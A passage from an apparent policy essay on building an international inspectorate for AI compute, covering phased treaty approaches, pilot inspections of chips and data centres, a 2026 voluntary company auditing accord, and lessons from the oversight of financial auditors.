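Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. British and American institutes already carry out part of the first phase by testing some new models before release. The summits have been less successful at producing common rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

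Belfield's order suits governments that are not yet ready to admit inspectors, because each phase requires a little more of them than the last. But it leaves inspection, which takes longest to prepare, until the end. The 2025 draft treaty avoids this delay but depends on an agreement between the United States and China that neither government has offered. It would also cover clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, so it would need a far larger inspectorate than the one estimated here.

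A better plan would develop inspection methods separately from diplomatic negotiations. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but network taps, sensors and secure chips still need research, money and adversarial testing. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments by companies, pilot projects with government institutes, and contests in which experts try to defeat the equipment, none of which requires a treaty.

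A few willing countries could train 30 inspectors in 2027 and have them count chips and read meters at volunteer sites. They could also build one isolated machine that year and use it in 2028 to try to repeat parts of a real training run. By 2029 they would know what an inspection costs and which methods fail. Until most chips had built-in meters, the inspectorate would have to rely on equipment fitted to existing sites.

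### From company auditors to inspectors

American companies have already accepted a limited form of outside checking. On 29 September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

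The audits could give a future inspectorate trained people, orderly records and companies used to answering outsiders' questions. But Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest collections of AI chips, are not among the six, and the accord does not bind developers in other countries.

A company's auditor also has a different job from an inspector. The company normally chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own controls, using records and sites the company provides. An international inspector would answer to all parties to a treaty, choose which chips to test and look for activity the company had not disclosed. If the company refused access, an auditor could resign or qualify the report, while an inspector's report would go to other governments, which could stop chip exports.

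Financial auditing offers one way to get from the first arrangement to the second. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved, the United States created a public board to inspect audit firms. For years China refused to let the board inspect audit firms there. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued, and in 2022 China let the board examine audit files in Hong Kong.

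An AI inspectorate could start similarly, by rechecking a sample of the auditors' work and visiting the data centres. Access to chips could replace access to stock exchanges as the incentive to accept inspection, at least for countries that import chips. China would probably guard training records more closely than company accounts, and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors recheck American auditors' work in return.
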